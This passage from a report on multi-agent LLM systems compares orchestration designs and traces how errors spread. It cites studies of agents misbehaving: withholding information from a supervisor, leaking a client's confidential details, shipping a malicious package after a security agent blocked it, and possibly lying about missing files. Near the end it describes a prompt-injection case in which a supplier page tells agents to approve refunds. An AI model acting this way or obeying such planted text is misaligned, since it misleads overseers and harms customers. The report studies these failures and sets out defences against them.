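Each worker, called an engineer, gets a structured assignment and a separate copy of the code. It tests its own work and submits it for merging. If the merge fails, the same engineer has to download the latest code and resolve the conflict. The manager then updates the graph and assigns the next task without waiting for the other engineers.

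CAID had two engineers on PaperBench, where agents reproduce a research paper in code, and four on Commit0, where they write a Python library.

| Benchmark and model | Score: one agent → CAID | Minutes | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 → 63.3 | 30 → 35 | $3.3 → $6.5 |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 → 45.4 | 20 → 24 | $2.8 → $4.7 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 → 36.1 | 42 → 51 | $1.1 → $2.6 |
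| Commit0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 → 59.1 | 12 → 26 | $1.9 → $8.1 |
| Commit0, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 → 46.5 | 15 → 23 | $2.5 → $7.3 |
| Commit0, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 → 57.0 | 13 → 32 | $1.6 → $4.5 |

The scores rose in every row, most for MiniMax. Giving a single agent 200 iterations instead of 100 changed its score little and sometimes lowered it, so running one agent for longer isn't a substitute for using a team.

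Separate copies of the workspace helped the Sonnet engineers. When they shared one workspace and the manager only told them to stay out of each other's files, they scored 55.5 on PaperBench, below the single agent. On Commit0, where the files and their dependencies are clearer, they scored 56.1 with the shared workspace, still above the single agent.

Geng and Neubig recommend starting with the team, because trying one agent first and then CAID adds up the costs of both. Their calculation assumes that CAID always runs, however well the single agent did. If a developer can tell from the tests that the first attempt succeeded, the team has to run only after a failure. With cost $s$ for one agent, $t$ for the team and a chance $f$ that the single agent fails, trying one agent first is cheaper when

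$$s + f\,t < t, \quad \text{or} \quad 1-f > \frac{s}{t}$$

For Sonnet on Commit0, $s/t$ is 0.23. Trying one agent first would save money if it fully solved more than 23% of the jobs.

### What goes wrong with a lead agent

A lead agent can hinder its workers by failing to pass on what they found. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, Agha and Miqdad (2026) compared three ways to write unit tests for 30 programming tasks. Each used Claude Sonnet 4 and ran three times on every task.

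| Design | Success | Median time | Cost per task | Median turns |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent | 81.1% | 35 seconds | $0.083 | 3 |
| Planner, then coder, then tester | 92.2% | 42 seconds | $0.089 | 4 |
| Supervisor with workers | 54.4% | 142 seconds | $0.308 | 10 |

The fixed sequence did best because the planner worked out the expected results before the coder wrote any tests. One task was to write tests for a function that checks whether two strings can be interleaved to make a third. The single agent wrongly assumed that "aaa" and "bbb" can't make "ababab", and introduced new mistakes while correcting that one. It succeeded in one of three runs. The coder in the fixed sequence received the right answers in the plan and, in the run that Agha and Miqdad describe, passed on the first attempt.

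The supervisor often failed to pass one worker's analysis to the next, then delegated the job again when the result was wrong. Agha and Miqdad found this in 10 of the 22 supervised cases they read closely, including all the failures. Forwarding the planner's full text, or storing it in a shared file, might remove much of the problem.

The gap between the supervisor and the other designs is far too large to be due to chance. The 11-point gap between the sequence and the single agent is less certain because there were only 30 tasks. Agha and Miqdad also didn't tune the prompts for each design, and writing unit tests is routine work that gives a supervisor little to replan.

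Agents also lose time waiting, as Claude Code's main agent did in the DeLM tests. CAID lets the manager act as soon as any engineer finishes, but CAID was still slower than a single agent in all six comparisons, because engineers wait for parts they depend on and the manager merges their work one piece at a time. When the manager also reviewed every piece, the pass rate on eight libraries rose from 55.1% to 60.2%, but the run time rose from 37 to 61 minutes.

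The lead's context window also limits the size of the team. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) writes the limit as

$$N m \le W$$

for $N$ agents that each send $m$ tokens to a lead with a window of $W$ tokens. With 5,000-token reports and a 200,000-token window, the lead has room for 40 reports and nothing else. CAID's manager summarises old rounds but keeps the dependency graph, the finished tasks and the unresolved errors word for word, or nearly so. MegaAgent adds levels of management. If nobody reads more than ten reports, three levels below the boss are enough for 1,000 workers, but a finding then passes through two managers before it reaches the top, and each may leave something out.

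Some leads and workers stop too soon. MegaAgent gives each agent a checklist, and if an agent quits with items left, an admin agent sends it back to work. If an agent refuses a task, the admin recruits another. CAID normally ends only when the team has merged every part in the graph or reached its limit on rounds. Agensh prompts any agent that has been idle for ten minutes, telling it that there is always new work. That suits a task with thousands of hidden tests, but in the shop it would probably lead agents to rewrite a page that already works. Because these prompts would keep agents working indefinitely, forty-five minutes before the end Agensh also tells them to stop adding features and merge what they have.

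A checklist or a graph doesn't help if the lead delegates the wrong tasks. In one CAID run on a machine-learning library, the manager never assigned the file `autodiff.py`, on which many tests depended, and the code passed 8.7% of the tests. In another run, the manager assigned the file and the code passed 34.3%. A single agent finished only part of the file, and its code passed 17.4%. More engineers make the manager's job harder. On Commit0, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four.

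It is unclear whether to spend money on a stronger lead agent or on stronger subagents. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the lead's ability mattered most, and letting the subagents reason at length helped little or did harm. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research, where strong subagents under a weak lead did better than weak subagents under a strong one. The right choice may depend on which agent does the difficult part, since a subagent that only runs a calculator needs less ability than one that has to judge a web page.

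### When to fix the steps

Fixed steps are the better choice when a job repeats, its order is known and a wrong action would do serious damage. The Chalmers sequence was cheap and reliable because the job needed only planning, coding and testing. Choosing steps during the run is more useful when the next step depends on what agents find, as in financial research or in rebuilding a program whose features nobody has listed. It also works better with a good test of progress, because otherwise the lead agent has to rely on its own judgement about when to stop.

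For jobs in between, the frequency of surprises matters. Suppose replanning adds cost $c$ to every job, surprises occur in a share $q$ of jobs, the lead solves a share $s$ of them, and each solution saves $h$ of a person's time. If replanning causes no new failures, it pays when

$$q\,s\,h > c$$

The supervisor in the Chalmers study cost $0.22 more per task than the fixed sequence. At that rate, if a person's help costs $10 and the lead agent can solve half the surprises, replanning saves money when more than about 4% of jobs contain a surprise. The shop could also start the lead agent only after a test fails, which would avoid the extra cost on ordinary invoices.

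A developer can combine the two approaches by fixing an outline in code and leaving the steps inside it to the agents:

```
tasks = lead.plan(request)
repeat at most 5 times:
    run each task whose dependencies are merged
    report = run_all_tests()              # the lead can't skip this
    if everything passes:
        ask a person to approve, then stop
    tasks = lead.revise(tasks, report)    # may add, drop or reorder tasks
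hand the job to a person
```

When the basket with two currencies fails, `revise` can add the `convert` function, but it can't remove the tests, continue for a sixth round or publish the page without approval. CAID and Agensh follow a similar outline. Agensh has no lead, but its prompt sets the same cycle for every agent, and the agents decide what to build.

The outline has to ensure that people make the decisions that belong to them. If someone reviews the work only at the end, the team may have already built the page around the wrong exchange rate. If the outline required approval before any new task that affects what customers pay, the team would have to ask the shop about the rate before E writes `convert`.

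## How errors arise, spread and are traced

Agha and Miqdad learned why their supervisor failed by reading its transcripts. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale. They collected traces from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. The systems worked on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks, using models from the GPT-4, Claude, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families.

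### Fourteen kinds of failure

Six experts first read 150 traces and named the failures they found, without a preset list. Annotators then labelled the same traces separately and rewrote the definitions where they disagreed. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled all 1,642 traces, and its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77.

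The table gives each kind's share of all the failures found.

| Failure | Share |
| :- | :- |
| **System design** | **44.2%** |
| Ignores the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| Repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| Loses earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% |
| **Between agents** | **32.3%** |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| Doesn't ask about something unclear | 6.8% |
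| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| Withholds information | 0.8% |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| **Checking the result** | **23.5%** |
| Stops too early | 6.2% |
| Doesn't check, or checks only part | 8.2% |
| Checks and reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

The largest entry in the middle group is a fault that a single agent can have too, so the group's total isn't the share of failures due to communication. Only three entries clearly concern what agents tell or ask each other: failing to ask, withholding information and ignoring input. Together they make up about 10%. That is probably an underestimate, because an annotator can spot withheld information only by noticing that the agent had it. In one run, a supervisor told another agent to log in with an email address. That agent had read that the login needed a phone number, but it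 tried the email address and didn't tell the supervisor.

The shares also depend on which systems and runs go into the sample. An earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 traces, put the three groups at 42%, 37% and 21%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. Clearer role descriptions raised its success on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. When they changed the workflow to end only after a senior agent confirmed that the team had addressed every review, success reached 40.6%.

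### What later studies added

*MASLab* (2025) found that answers in the wrong format, a kind of failure not listed in the table, caused 53% of AgentVerse's failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 57% on MATH. AgentVerse was running on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' fault categories to newer models. Wrong verdicts by a checker distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other fault. With Gemini 3 Flash, they occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and with GPT-OSS-120B, in 94% and 50%. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because when a run ends with a wrong answer, a checker has often approved that answer.

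The largest follow-up uses current models and agents that work for different people or companies. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor in 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation. They found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source without being prompted to. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on website text that a teammate had quoted, without opening any of the sites.

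Some agents noticed contradictions but did nothing to resolve them. A shopping agent read a merchant's claim that an item would be back in 18 days, saw a warehouse list showing units in stock, and abandoned the purchase. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automatic labelling, so they may have missed exceptions. They also don't estimate how often each failure occurs.

### One false claim, four routes

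Suppose agent A reads an outdated comment in the online shop's code and wrongly concludes that `price(item)` returns amounts with tax included.

If A sends this claim to B in a direct message, B leaves the tax off the invoice. C, which tests the page, still expects tax, so its test fails and exposes the error. A can then correct the claim with one more message, but B also has to fix the code it has already written.

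If A broadcasts the claim, C changes its test to match, so the invoice and the test agree but are both wrong. A broadcast can therefore mislead the agents that would otherwise have caught the mistake.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave false facts to teams of Qwen models answering questions that required several documents. Averaged over six workflows, an error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while the same error in the input shared by all the agents lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The damage also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange results freely, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a feedback loop. The false facts came with the task rather than from another agent, so the experiment only approximates a broadcast.

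Discussion doesn't reliably remove a shared error. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim gains credibility as more agents repeat it, because they treat agreement as evidence. Discussion can also suppress a correct minority view, as criticism from other agents did in a forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

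If A writes the claim into `interfaces.md`, it misleads only the agents that open the file, but it keeps misleading them after A has finished. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 540 invented claims. In each run, one agent promoted a claim to five others through messages and articles on a small simulated web. Any agent that accepted the claim then published an article supporting it.

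When asked about the claims with no messages or articles to read, the models accepted at most 9% of them. After ten rounds, average acceptance ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-5.5 at 50%. These figures probably overstate the danger for facts that an agent can check, because the claims concerned invented things and the simulated web began with no pages about them. An agent that finds several articles about a new product, and none against it, has some reason to believe the product exists.

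In a separate test with two small models, Yu, Wang and colleagues removed the promoting agent halfway through, and acceptance five rounds later had changed by less than one point. By contrast, with Qwen3-8B, adding articles that refuted the claim lowered acceptance from 84% to 57%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 28%. In the shop, someone who corrects `interfaces.md` should therefore also notify the agents that have already read it.

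In a workflow, the claim travels with A's report to every later step that receives it. A fixed pipeline in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* produced a confident forecast from thin evidence because the later steps never examined what the first had found. A later step can also correct an error, for instance if B opens `price.py` and reads the function itself. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) follows individual claims along chains of agents and treats errors as something that can grow, shrink or disappear.

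### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a workflow has ten steps, each right 95% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent and nobody checks for them, the workflow is right $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. The chances multiply in the same way when a detail passes through several handoffs.

Now add a check after each step. The check catches a share $c$ of the errors, and the agent then gets one more attempt. If a step is right with probability $p$, the check raises this to

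$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

With $c = 0.8$, each step is right 98.8% of the time, and the whole workflow 89% of the time. Using the same check only at the end, with one complete rerun if the result is rejected, lowers the workflow's figure to 79%. It also adds about 3.2 steps per job on average, compared with 0.4 when the agents check after each step. If the check after each step also rejects a tenth of the correct results, the 89% falls to 84%.

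The largest uncertainty is $c$. If the checker is a copy of the model that did the work, it may misread the same comment in the same way. Copies of one model share their training, and in most teams they also share sources and parts of their instructions, so their errors tend to occur together. A checker that catches only 20% of the errors brings the workflow to 66%, hardly better than with no check.

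A workflow can succeed more often when its errors are concentrated in the same jobs. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, all of which must be right. If each step is right 95% of the time in every job, about 60% of jobs succeed. If instead half the jobs are easy, with steps that are right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with steps at 91%, the average is still 95% but about 65% of jobs succeed, because more of the errors fall in jobs that would probably have failed anyway. In a vote, however, shared errors remove the benefit of having several voters.

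### Which votes to check

Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated, without running any agents, how shared errors affect a vote and which votes a verifier should then check. In their model, nine workers each vote yes or no, and the majority decides. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, a shared problem such as a false source makes each worker wrong 80% of the time. Including these cases raises the majority's overall error rate from 2% to 11.6%.

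A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict, but it checks only about a quarter of the cases. The obvious cases to check are those with close votes (5–4 or 6–3). The table compares this choice with others and shows the effect of more severe shared failures.

| Share of final verdicts that are wrong | Workers wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure | Workers wrong 90% of the time |
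| :- | :- | :- |
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Check cases at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Check close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Check where the expected gain is largest | 7.93% | 6.73% |

In the severe case, checking close votes does worse than checking at random. A misled group now often agrees completely, so many of the errors are in unanimous votes. The chance that a unanimous vote is wrong is approximately

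$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9^9}{0.1 \times 0.9^9 + 0.9 \times 0.8^9} \approx 0.24$$

The top line counts cases where a shared failure makes all nine workers wrong. The second term below it counts ordinary cases where all nine are right. The best policy therefore checks unanimous votes first.

All of this assumes that the verifier doesn't share the workers' error. If shared failures always mislead the verifier too, checking every case in the milder setting leaves 11.80% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than with no checks. Giving the verifier a separate source is therefore more important than giving it more cases. A team also can't know in advance how severe its shared failures are. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest sampling cases with known answers, including both close and unanimous votes, and measuring how often the majority and the verifier are wrong in each group.

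### Finding where an error began

Suppose a customer complains that an invoice has no tax. Someone has to work back from the wrong total to the first false statement.

To trace an error through messages, an investigator needs each message to carry its own identifier and that of the message it answers, as well as the task identifier that Roitman recommends. Starting from the invoice task, the investigator finds A's message to B, and then the outdated comment in A's history. If A had repeated another agent's claim without naming that agent, the investigator could trace the claim no further than A. Shekkizhar and colleagues found such gaps in final records, so nobody could connect an action to the person's instruction that authorised it.

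Tracing an error through a shared store requires a record of each version and its author. The record might show that agent A wrote a false entry in version 12 of `interfaces.md` at 12:04. If the harness also logs reads, the record can show that agent B read the entry at 12:10 and identify every other agent that saw it. PatchBoard's log also identifies which part of the record each agent saw before it wrote.

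In a workflow, an investigator can compare each step's logged output with the facts. If an error persists once it appears, the investigator can find where it began by binary search. Checking the middle step shows which half contains the first error, and repeating the check within that half finds the error among ten steps in at most four checks.

Yu, Lu and colleagues automated part of the search. The agent whose work got worst isn't necessarily the source, because it may have inherited bad input. For each agent $v$, their method takes the decline in its work, $\Delta h_v$, and subtracts the part that its inputs explain:

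$$r_v = \max\Big(0,\ \Delta h_v - \sum_{u} w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Big)$$

The sum covers the agents $u$ whose work $v$ receives, and $w_{vu}$ is how strongly $v$ usually declines when $u$ does. If A's report gets worse by 0.3, B's page gets worse by 0.5, and B usually loses 1.5 times as much as A, then A accounts for 0.45 of B's decline. That leaves 0.05 for B and 0.3 for A, so A is the more likely source of the problem even though B's page got worse by more.

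In tests where researchers had disabled one agent, this method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent with the largest decline. However, it needs a fault-free run of the same task for comparison, which a team rarely has when a new job goes wrong.

### What a human overseer can see

| Mechanism | What a person can follow | What remains hard to see |
| :- | :- | :- |
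| Direct messages | Who told whom, and when | The overall state of the job, because it is spread over many conversations |
| Broadcast or group chat | One conversation in order | Which agents acted on what they read |
| Shared store | The current state and its history | Who relied on an entry |
| Workflow | The input and output of each step | What the agent did inside a step |

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, so nobody can read all their private conversations as they happen. A shared store or a workflow gives the overseer fewer places to look. None of these approaches shows why an agent made a claim, and if agents pass on model states instead of text, the overseer cannot read the messages either.

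The final result can also hide problems in the conversation. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a client's agent and a vendor's agent settled a dispute for $24,000. The settlement passed all ten checks on the outcome, even though the vendor's agent had told the client confidential details about the cause of the fault. When an agent reports that a file was "not provided", an outsider needs logs of what that agent could open to tell whether the report was a mistake or a lie.

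Seeing a problem doesn't help unless someone can stop the work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checks on each component can't replace feedback on the whole system that reaches a person able to act on it. In another of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a security agent marked a malicious software package as blocked, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. The warning was only a message, so it couldn't stop the release. A workflow could have used the same verdict to keep the release step from starting.

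### Text that acts as an instruction

A language model reads its instructions and its working material as one text, and it can confuse the two. Suppose a supplier's product page contains an instruction for AI agents to approve all refunds for that product. The agent that reads the page may follow the instruction, or it may copy it into a summary for another agent. The second agent then receives it under the first agent's name, with no sign that it came from outside. If the instruction is copied into a shared file, every agent that later reads the file will encounter it.

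False information can enter the same way. In a case that Yu, Wang and colleagues cite, paid services posted many articles online about a smart wristband that doesn't exist, and several AI assistants recommended it.

Four defences help against different parts of the problem. The table shows how each applies to A's mistake about tax and to the supplier's hidden instruction.

| Defence | False claim that prices include tax | Supplier's instruction to approve refunds |
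| :- | :- | :- |
| Typed fields | No help: "tax included: yes" is a valid entry | Keep the sentence out of a number or date field, but not out of a description |
| Recorded origin | Shows that A relied on an old comment | Shows that the text came from a supplier |
| Write permissions | No help: A may edit this entry | Stop an agent without refund rights from approving one |
| Validation | A test against a known invoice catches it | A rule that every refund needs a matching return catches it |

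*Maat* (2026) describes automatic checks at each handoff for required fields and for names that should match from one agent to the next. In *PatchBoard*'s fault tests, however, switching a plain blackboard to structured entries reduced the acceptance of malformed entries from 81% to 23%, but the acceptance of false claims only from 70% to 66%.

A record of where a claim came from helps an investigator more than it helps the agents. When Yu, Wang and colleagues labelled the original pages of their simulated web as official, acceptance of false claims fell only from 84% to 83%. The test was weak because it labelled the reliable pages but not the false articles. Warnings on the false articles might have worked better, but someone would first have to identify them.

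Permissions are cruder than validation, but the harness enforces them, so they still hold when an agent has accepted false text. In the shop, the agent that reads suppliers' pages shouldn't be able to issue refunds, and the agent that issues refunds should look up the customer's return in the order database and never rely on another agent's summary.
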